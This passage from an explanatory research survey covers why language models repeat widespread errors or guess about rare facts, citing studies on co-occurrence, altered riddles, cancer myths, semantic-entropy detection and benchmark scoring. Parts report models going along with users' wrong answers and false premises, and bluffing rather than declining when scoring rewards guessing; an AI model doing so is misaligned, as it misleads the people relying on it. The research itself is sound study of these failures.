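The rest of the document may give another clue to whether a statement is true. If a page claims that the Moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false than one on an average page. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and shows why a model would benefit from using the pattern.

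In their simplified setting, each training example makes two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both contain randomly chosen answers. A model that has learned the correct answers can check the first statement and use the result to predict the second. If there are very many possible answers, this reduces the average penalty on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

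This is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an example is true. It equals 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.14 bits when 98% are, so the benefit is smaller when false documents are rare. The formula also assumes that the two statements are always true together or false together, which is an extreme version of the pattern in real text.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small networks on such examples. The networks first memorised the answer for each subject. Later, their internal activity began to separate true examples from false ones, and they became more confident in the memorised answer to the second question when the first statement was true.

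Their evidence from real text is weaker. Annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events in a collection of news articles as certainly false. The chance that two events from the same article both had this label was 0.09%, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would then contain a "false" event without making a false statement. The result is therefore more direct evidence that denied events cluster than that false statements do.

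*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a broader explanation that could cover both style and clustering. According to its persona hypothesis, a model groups writers who share features and uses these groups to distinguish true statements from false ones. For example, the model would be more likely to continue a page that resembles a medical encyclopaedia with accurate claims, even on a subject that few such pages discuss. This could explain how a model gets a fact right when half the documents about it are wrong.

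Under these accounts, a model has no direct access to the truth. In Ravfogel and colleagues' setting, the true answer is by definition the one that appears most often with a subject. If most documents shared an error, the model would learn by the same process to treat the error as true and the correction as false. Style and clustering can extend a model's reliability from well-documented facts to disputed ones, but they help much less when otherwise reliable sources repeat the same error.

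### What is true and what sounds true

Whether a model treats a statement as true may also depend on how plausible the statement sounds. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using saved versions of two openly documented model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, from different points in pretraining. They first showed the model obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled true or false. One of the false claims was that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

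A model could label the obvious examples correctly by judging either what is true or what sounds true. Only the test claims can show which rule it is using. Wen and colleagues found that models repeatedly switched between the two rules during pretraining, so more training did not steadily improve their ability to distinguish true claims from those that only sound true.

The same thing happened on the paper's other tests of whether a model follows a tempting pattern. In one, the answers to the first three simple sums were 1, 2 and 3, but the answer to the next was not 4. OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Averaging the parameters of five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't remove them, and larger models still switched back and forth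 on harder tasks.

Wen and colleagues suggest that different ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. A model probably doesn't forget the length of a day on Mercury and relearn it within a few tens of billions of tokens. It may well store the fact throughout but fail to use it when the prompt also suggests a simpler rule. If so, document counts can't fully predict the answer, because the model may have learned the fact from those documents and still choose an answer because it sounds plausible.

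These tests used base models and prompts designed to elicit false answers. Post-training could make a model follow one rule more consistently, so the swings don't show that a finished assistant's answers about misconceptions would vary in the same way.

### Does text that debunks a claim also teach it?

A page that debunks a myth usually has to repeat it. Whether this helps or harms a model may depend partly on word order, because a model predicts each token only from the text before it. Suppose a page begins, "People use only 10% of their brains," then continues, "This is false." The first sentence trains the model to predict the claim just as it would on a page that promotes the myth. Only the second sentence teaches the model to follow the claim with a denial. If the page begins "It is a myth that", the model instead learns to expect the claim after those words.

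In either case, the same parameters also produce answers in other contexts, so the order alone doesn't determine what the model will state when asked. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on false claims clearly labeled as false, on the grounds that this teaches them what to avoid.

Jia and colleagues' results suggest that debunking text helps somewhat. For most of the claims, more documents opposed the claim than supported it, and the models denied the claims in 85% of their answers to direct questions. But denials fell to 54% when the question presupposed the claim, perhaps because models learn to deny a myth mainly where its truth is being discussed. Post-training could also explain the high rate of denial, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the debunking pages.

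Two results from Slocum and colleagues also show how much context matters. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. They also put a meaningless tag at the start of each false document, without training the model to predict the tag. The tag made the model less likely to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations, but the model still gave the false answer when asked. A label at the top of a page may therefore have more effect on when a model mentions a claim than on whether the model learns it. However, a meaningless tag is only a rough substitute for the word "false", and a direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without the denial.

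Correcting a false claim later may not undo all its effects on a model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and tested their factual answers and their choices in a game that depended on the facts. At one level of exposure, the models chose the planted answer 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly, but they made the matching choices in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthful training. Training on accurate corrections restored the factual answers but not the decisions based on them.

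A text can also mislead without a false number. Tian and Rizoiu examined real posts about bushfires that inflated the number of arson arrests. Some models trained on the posts no longer repeated the inflated number but still said people had been arrested for arson. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording led models to make this claim even when the text gave the lower count of 24.

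## In which cases does a model repeat a widespread error?

When researchers plant false documents in training data, they know which text caused each false answer. With a commercial chatbot, they usually have only the wrong answer and a guess about which text caused it, and some guesses are much better than others. A model can repeat a mistake that many people have written down, but it can also give false answers after training only on accurate documents.

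### Words that often appear together

A model that simply picks the word it has most often seen with "Canada" will name Toronto as the capital if more documents in its training text mention Canada with Toronto than with Ottawa. Kang and Choi (2023) use this hypothetical example in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* to explain what they call co-occurrence bias. They observed similar errors in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J gave London instead of Detroit as the birthplace of a man named Tim Mitchell. In its training text, 246 documents mention Tim Mitchell and London, but only 19 mention Tim Mitchell and Detroit. It also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which belongs to Nokia. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

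Kang and Choi gave GPT-J and three smaller models unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is", covering 41 kinds of fact. All four models were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte corpus, so the researchers could count the documents that mention each subject with each possible answer. They also tested a rule that uses no language model. It takes a list of answers that suit the kind of question and picks the one that appears with the subject in the most documents. The rule was right about 60% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-J.

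In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared in more of the subject's documents than the right answer did, so most of its errors don't fit the explanation that it picks the answer seen more often with the subject. The figure rose to 95% for facts whose right answer appeared in fewer than about one in 64 of the subject's documents. Part of that rise is to be expected, because almost any plausible wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. A fairer test would compare GPT-J's wrong answers with wrong answers picked at random, but Kang and Choi don't report this comparison. They report that, for these rarest facts, GPT-J's answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average. That is a high share, but names such as London and France appear in so many documents that the model may simply favour common names.

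A model can make this kind of error without any false text in its training data, because documents can mention both Bell Labs and Google without claiming that Google owns Bell Labs. Accuracy still correlated with the counts in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the Pile as a substitute for their secret training text, but Kang and Choi did not analyse those models' wrong answers in the same way. The strongest recent models have stored most well-documented facts, so their remaining mistakes of this kind are probably about obscure subjects rather than capital cities.

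### Questions that resemble famous ones

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, and many web pages explain why.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, kept the doors and the host but changed the prize. Two doors hide sheep, one of which is worth a fortune, and only the contestant can tell the sheep apart. The host opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. Imagine 300 games:

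- In 100 games, the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, and the host always reveals the ordinary one.
- In 100 games, it hides the car, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep in about 50 of them.
- In 100 games, it hides the ordinary sheep, so the host can't reveal it.

The host reveals the ordinary sheep in 150 games, and in 100 of those the contestant has already picked the valuable one. Staying therefore wins two times out of three, the reverse of the answer to the standard Monty Hall problem, but several models still advised switching.

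The study tested eight models, each with and without thinking. They averaged 96% on 50 ordinary textbook problems in probability and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. GPT-5.4 with thinking did best on the counterintuitive problems, scoring 84%. Those problems may simply be harder, so the gap doesn't measure the influence of famous answers. Avena and colleagues also compared well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that have the same structure. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on the disguised versions on average, and models without thinking did worst. This suggests that models benefit from recognising a famous problem. Showing that recognition misleads them requires a problem with a changed answer, like the one about the sheep.

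In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested 30 altered riddles, nearly all of which had different answers from the originals. In one original, someone has to choose between a room on fire, a room with an assassin, and a room with a lion that hasn't eaten for three years. The lion's room is safe because the lion must have starved. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food. Nine models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly.

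The researchers also tested how well the models remembered the originals by giving them the first 40% of each riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Originals recalled almost word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
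| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, memorizing the original one standard deviation better would lower that chance to about 43%. The analysis accounted for differences in riddle difficulty and model ability, so this is fairly good evidence that the famous text causes some of the errors. But memorizing the originals doesn't always lead to the error, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many of them as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered riddles.

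As with Bell Labs, the training text can be entirely accurate. The answer on the web is right for the original riddle, but the model gives it for the altered one too. The altered riddles may also be partly to blame, because many end with "How is that possible?", which suggests a trick even when there isn't one.

The models in this study answered without reasoning first, which probably lowered their scores. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o only 29.5%, although models solved the originals almost perfectly. The researchers attribute the gap between o3 and GPT-4o to reasoning, but other differences between the two models could also explain it. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small but crucial changes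 to 158 simple problems, mostly at primary-school level. Accuracy often fell by more than 60%, and o1, an earlier reasoning model, also failed on such problems.

Some altered puzzles are too odd to prove much. In one from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. The river is frozen in the familiar version, but here the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A model could miss that answer without having recited a memorized one.

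The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, but two later models seem to have made the same kind of mistake on the black hole problem in *TheoPhysEval*.

### Errors that nobody had corrected

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, found that the phrase probably came from scans of two papers from the 1950s, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. The scanning process joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron microscopy" in the next.

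To test language models for the phrase, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri gave each model snippets of the 1950s papers to continue (*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, 2025). GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers then compared developers' disclosures about their training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. They could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

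The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text, so GPT-2 might have failed even if the phrase was in its corpus. The prompts also came from the papers that the scanning had garbled, so they test whether a model has memorized those passages, not whether it would use the phrase when helping someone write a new paper.

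Language models may not have introduced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" into all 22 papers that Google Scholar listed as containing it in April 2025. The phrase appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and Snoswell and colleagues think a translation error explains both uses.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is extremely rare compared with a popular myth. A model could still learn it because no document contradicted it. Nobody had a reason to write that no such technique exists. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the phrase when tested. News articles have since explained the mistake, so newer models may have learned that it is an error, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test.

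Even when someone finds the text behind an error, the model may not have got it from training data. The news site 404 Media traced Google's AI advice to put glue on pizza to a joke on Reddit. Freethink presents this as a case of flawed training data, but Google's AI summaries draw on search results, so a search may have supplied the joke when someone asked the question. In that case, removing it from the training data would have made no difference.

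Wrong credit for a mathematical discovery is harder to correct because the result is often named after the wrong person. Johann Bernoulli discovered l'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding limits, but textbooks name it after l'Hôpital. ChatGPT gave mixed answers to a quiz about misattributions in the history of mathematics, although the misconceptions in it were decades old. Training text is a likely cause, since far more documents presumably connect the rule with l'Hôpital than with Bernoulli.

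A mixed score could also mean that the model guessed. The wrong answers would help settle this. A model that names the person who usually gets the credit is probably repeating a shared error, while one that names various other mathematicians is probably guessing. Without the wrong answers and a count of the documents that make each attribution, the quiz is weak evidence.

There is even less evidence on whether models repeat technical confusions that spread through forums, such as the idea that post-training adds a removable filter. It is reasonable to expect that they do, but no study seems to have counted the posts containing such a confusion and then tested models on it.

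### Myths inside patients' questions

Cancer myths, by contrast, have plenty of published corrections. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 994 myths from public web pages, such as a hospital's list of seven myths about colorectal cancer. They then had language models write questions in which a patient or relative takes a myth for granted. In one, someone asks what to expect now that their mother has advanced lymphoma and her companions have told her she will get no treatment. Some advanced lymphomas are curable, but the model's reply described palliative care and didn't question the companions' claim.

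Cancer doctors checked 585 questions that each contained a false assumption. Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected the assumption 27.2% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.8% and GPT-4o 5.8%. ChatGPT had done far better when asked about cancer myths directly. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* (2023), experts judged 96.9% of its answers accurate on 13 questions from the US National Cancer Institute's page about common myths.

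The way Zhu and colleagues chose their questions exaggerates this contrast. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote questions and tried to answer them, and the researchers kept only those where the answer ignored the false assumption. About half the questions they kept at this stage came from GPT-4o, which helps explain its very low score. But GPT-4-Turbo, which took no part in the selection, still corrected only 15.4%.

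In some of the failures, the model omits useful information rather than repeating a widespread error. For example, one question asks how often a man with melanoma should have his skin examined, and the expected correction is that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or internal organs.

Zhu and colleagues did not examine training data, but they took their myths from web pages that also correct them, so models had probably seen many of the corrections. Models may still fail to correct a myth partly because a worried relative's question doesn't look much like a list of myths and facts. This would fit Jia and colleagues' finding that models denied false medical claims less often when the question presupposed them.

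Models may also accept a false assumption because they tend to agree with users. In another part of their study, Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong answer to each probability problem, which lowered accuracy by 11% in relative terms. When the user also gave a faulty argument, taken from another model's failed attempt at the same problem, accuracy fell by 34%. The models can't have learned those arguments from the web, so this kind of failure can occur even when the training text doesn't contain the error.

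A simple check would be to ask the same model about each myth directly. If the model rejects the myth in that case but accepts it when a patient's question contains it, the model has learned the correct fact, and false documents are probably not the main cause of the error.

Zhu and colleagues tested no model newer than early 2025. The newer GPT-5 usually addressed the false assumptions in *MedRedFlag*'s health questions, but it often went along with them too.

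### Fields full of conflicting advice

In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers and judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, meaning that someone who followed the advice without professional guidance could choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

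Results varied more by topic than by chatbot. The researchers scored each topic by comparing its ratings with what an even spread of problems would produce. A negative score means fewer problems than expected. Vaccines scored −2.57 and cancer −2.12, while stem cells scored +1.25, athletic performance +3.74 and nutrition +4.35.

The usual explanation is the quality of the text online. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, one of the researchers behind the study, describes nutrition and athletic performance as full of commercial claims and pseudoscience. This is an interpretation, since the researchers didn't measure any training text. In BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, they add that chatbots also learn from forums and social media, while the scientific papers they learn from are mostly the 30% to 50% that are free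 to read.

Jia and colleagues found plenty of conflicting advice about vaccines too, so conflicting advice can't be the whole explanation. Models may do better on vaccines because health authorities and journalists have published so many corrections, or because developers pay special attention to the topic in post-training. Rigorous evidence is also thinner in nutrition, as beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) notes. Different experts rated each topic, so those in nutrition may also have been stricter.

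Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. beSpacific illustrates the study with a question about which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. This question assumes that such clinics exist, so the study partly measures the same weakness as Cancer-Myth. The study's questions were also designed to push chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary users would probably see fewer bad answers. The chatbots date from February 2025, and the results may not hold for current versions.

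### What would prove that training text caused an error?

Document counts can show that an error appeared in the training data more often than its correction. They are more convincing when they predict which wrong answer a model will give. For example, if GPT-J consistently chose the company that appears in the most documents with Bell Labs over equally famous technology companies, its general preference for famous names couldn't explain the choice. But even an accurate prediction only shows a correlation, and outsiders can't count the training documents of most commercial models.

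Tracing an error to training data works best when the error is so peculiar that a model is very unlikely to produce it independently. Nobody would invent "vegetative electron microscopy" by reasoning about microscopes, so if a model produces the phrase, it almost certainly appeared in the training data. This argument is much weaker for the answer "switch" in the sheep puzzle, because people who have never heard of Monty Hall also make mistakes with probability. If a model's training corpus is open, researchers could also search it for a distinctive phrase.

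The strongest test is to train two models whose data differ only in the documents suspected of causing the error. Kandpal and colleagues did this for correct answers by deleting the documents that supported them, but nobody seems to have done it for the errors described here. A good version would delete the suspected documents from one model's corpus and the same number of unrelated documents from the other's, so that both train on the same amount of text.

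The results should differ depending on the cause:

- Without the garbled papers and any copies of the phrase, a model should stop producing "vegetative electron microscopy".
- Without the lion riddle, a model should do worse on the original and better on the altered version.
- Without the documents that mention both Bell Labs and Google, a model should name Google less often, even if none of those documents was false.
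- Without pages that promote cancer myths, a model should correct patients more often if those pages are to blame, but hardly at all if the cause is a tendency to agree with users.

Training a large model twice is very expensive, so researchers would probably have to use small ones, which may retain too little of the suspect text to make the error at all. A cheaper option is to continue training an existing open model on documents that contain the error, as Slocum and colleagues did with invented claims. This can show that such text can cause the error, but not that it did so in a particular chatbot. For a commercial model, only the developer could run the deletion test.

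## How can these two kinds of error be detected and reduced?

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it the same question several times. If the model is guessing about a rare fact, its answer tends to change between attempts, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. Repetition is less useful for detecting a learned misconception, such as ChatGPT's endorsement of learning styles, because the model tends to give the same answer each time.

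When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question just twice and decline those on which its answers disagreed, most of its wrong answers disappeared. The remaining errors were those where it gave the same wrong answer both times.

Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't perfectly separate errors by cause. A model may keep making the same guess if that guess is much more likely than the others, which may be why all four of the faulty references that Niimi printed were dated 2023. Answers based on a misconception can also vary, because a model that gives answers in the same proportions as its training documents will sometimes give the less common one.

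### Measuring how much the answers disagree

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure based on repeated questioning to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when they asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D instead.

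The simplest version of the method needs only the text of the answers:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Another language model can make this judgement.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).
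4. Flag the question if H is above a chosen threshold.

The table applies this to three questions, with invented counts.

| Question | Ten answers, by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 Paris | 0 |
| What does sotorasib target? | 6 KRAS G12C, 4 KRAS G12D | 0.67 |
| Do pupils learn better when lessons match their learning style? | 10 yes | 0 |

Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. The method correctly flags the second question. It doesn't distinguish the first from the third, although one answer is right and the other is a myth.

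Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler entropy measure, which counts every change of wording as a different answer, did so 69% of the time. The models date from 2023, and the test included all wrong answers, even those the models gave consistently, which Farquhar and colleagues did not expect the method to catch.

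The researchers also tested the method on a case close to the long tail, using biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. Disagreement between the answers exposed false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

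The grouping step can cause false alarms. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the software counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on errors it wasn't designed to catch. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's likeliest answer, and inconsistent otherwise. On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and question set. On self-consistent errors, it did so 36% to 54% of the time, which is about chance or worse. It can fall below chance because right answers sometimes vary a little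 in meaning, which gives them higher entropy than errors that never vary.

This result follows almost by definition, since the researchers sorted the errors with the same kind of sampling that the method relies on. The more informative result is that other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations scored 86% to 96% on inconsistent errors and 75% to 86% on self-consistent ones. The activations therefore contain some sign of self-consistent errors even when the answers don't, though it is weaker than the sign of inconsistent ones.

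Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause but did not test this. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because a model that reliably gives the right answer would be marked consistently wrong wherever the key is wrong. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely answers, so some of the self-consistent errors might vary at a higher temperature.

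Agreement between repeated answers can mislead on reasoning problems too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them.

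When Ding shuffled the options, some of this agreement turned out to come from an answer's position on the list, not from knowledge. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to them. The more lasting finding is that the model that agreed with itself most was not the most accurate.

### Checking one model against another

Comparing answers from different models can catch errors that checking one model's consistency misses. This works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will agree on a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, and 2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they instead give the same wrong answer on 15% of questions and each also err on a different 5%, 17% of the answers they agree on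 will be wrong.

The evidence on how often models share errors is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They used this low overlap to improve detection. For answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, adding the Llama model's internal activations raised the classifier's score on self-consistent science errors from 82.5% to 87.9%.

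Models share errors much more often on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same answer substantially more often than the one time in three expected from random choice among three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, which makes it harder to check one strong model with another. In a small exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance, but only for the two smaller sizes.

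Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone. If the models' errors had been independent and evenly spread, a vote would have been right on well over 90% of questions, even if all 15 models had been as weak as the worst one, which scored 57.7%.

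Few popular myths concern Colombian law, so shared answers don't prove that the models learned the same error from their training text. The models may have fallen back on the law of better-documented countries, or one wrong option may have looked more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that how often two models agree on a wrong answer depends on the number of possible answers and on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general. That would help explain why Tan and colleagues, who used open questions and a stricter definition, found so much less overlap.

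Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker reassurance than it would be from independent witnesses.

### How often models decline to answer

A model that lacks a rare fact could also admit it. AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist facts, measures this with a figure that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

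The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false.

The table gives results from two Artificial Analysis announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting that controls how much thinking a model does before it answers.

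| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | October |

Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and Argon 48%. Out of 1,000 questions, Carbon would give about 580 right answers and 46 wrong ones, and Argon would give about 480 right and 21 wrong. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's score of 48 and rate of 50% imply about 650 right answers and 175 wrong ones, which is roughly 70 more right answers and 130 more wrong ones than Carbon.

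How often a model guesses depends on more than how much it knows. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, although accuracy had risen only modestly.

A higher rate doesn't always mean more false answers. A model that gives 600 right answers, 200 wrong ones and 200 refusals has a rate of 50%. If its successor gives 700 right answers, 180 wrong ones and 120 refusals, the rate rises to 60% even though it gives fewer wrong answers. So the rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't by itself show that the newer model makes more false statements.

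### Why scoring encourages guessing

On a test that counts only correct answers, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Without a penalty for wrong answers, developers have a reason to build models that attempt every question. Kalai and colleagues compare models with students who bluff in exams, and Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar point when it launched AA-Omniscience.

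If a benchmark deducts *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The overall score in AA-Omniscience uses *k* = 1, so a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. With *k* = 3, it would have to be more than 75% likely to be right.

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Opus 5.5 beats both Gemini models on accuracy alone, but Carbon leads on overall score with 54, ahead of Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few special tests of this kind will be enough while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing, so they want to change how existing tests are scored.

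Better scoring should mainly reduce guesses about rare facts. If a model gives a popular myth a probability of 95%, answering still has a higher expected score than declining under either penalty.

### Remedies for each kind of error

Retrieval and declining to answer leave the model's stored knowledge unchanged. Developers can also change what the model trains on, or which answers they reward in post-training. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Beyond Math and Code*, using a corpus to decide which statements to reward. The table compares five remedies, but the tests differ too much to rank the remedies by their results.

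| Remedy | Rare facts | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A passage from the corpus raised nanochat's accuracy from 22% to 48% | Acceptance of myths fell from 8% to zero for Llama 4 but rose from 8% to 10% for Gemini |
| More training on rare material | Accuracy on hospital abbreviations was 61% for a general model and 84% for MeLLaMA | No direct test |
| Rewording rare facts | Ten paraphrases worked about as well as ten identical copies | No direct test |
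| Filtering out false documents | No direct test | False answers were 27–33% when half the texts were false and 5–9% when a tenth were |
| Rewarding statements that the corpus supports | Accuracy rose by 8.1 points on PopQA and 2.3 on SimpleQA | Accuracy rose by 9.6 points on TruthfulQA |

Retrieval is the obvious way to reduce errors on rare facts, as long as a good source exists and the search finds it. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial legal tools with retrieval still answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly. For misconceptions, the result depends on which sources rank first in the search. When Mollick tested ChatGPT on learning styles, the top Google result promoted the myth, so retrieval could have introduced the same error.

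**More training on rare material** helped MeLLaMA, but its extra text included notes from the same database as the test. Simply repeating material is less dependable, and Miao and Kearns got mixed results when they repeated biographies. A developer would also have to choose which rare facts to repeat from an enormous number. To reduce a shared error, the extra documents would have to contain the correction, because adding text with the same mix of error and correction would leave the balance unchanged.

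**Rewording** could plausibly help. If models recall a fact best when a question resembles the text they learned it from, they should recall it more easily when the training data states it in ten different ways. Chang and colleagues compared paraphrases with copies, but they didn't ask the models any questions, so their comparison doesn't really test this.

**Filtering** has only indirect support. The figures in the table come from Churina and colleagues, who varied the share of false texts in further training on 52 facts. Nobody seems to have removed misconceptions from an ordinary corpus and retrained a model. Documents that support disputed medical claims come largely from commercial sites, blogs and news articles, but filtering out all such sites could also delete the single obituary that gives a scholar's birthday. It would also do little about the learning-styles misconception, which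 recent research papers mostly endorse.

**Corpus-based rewards** use document counts during training. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning. A small program picked out the subject and object of each sentence, and an index counted how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence received a penalty of 0.2 if the count was zero, a penalty of 0.1 if it was 1 to 4, and a reward of 0.1 if it was 20 or more. The model also received a reward for a correct final answer. After training, it answered without access to the counts.

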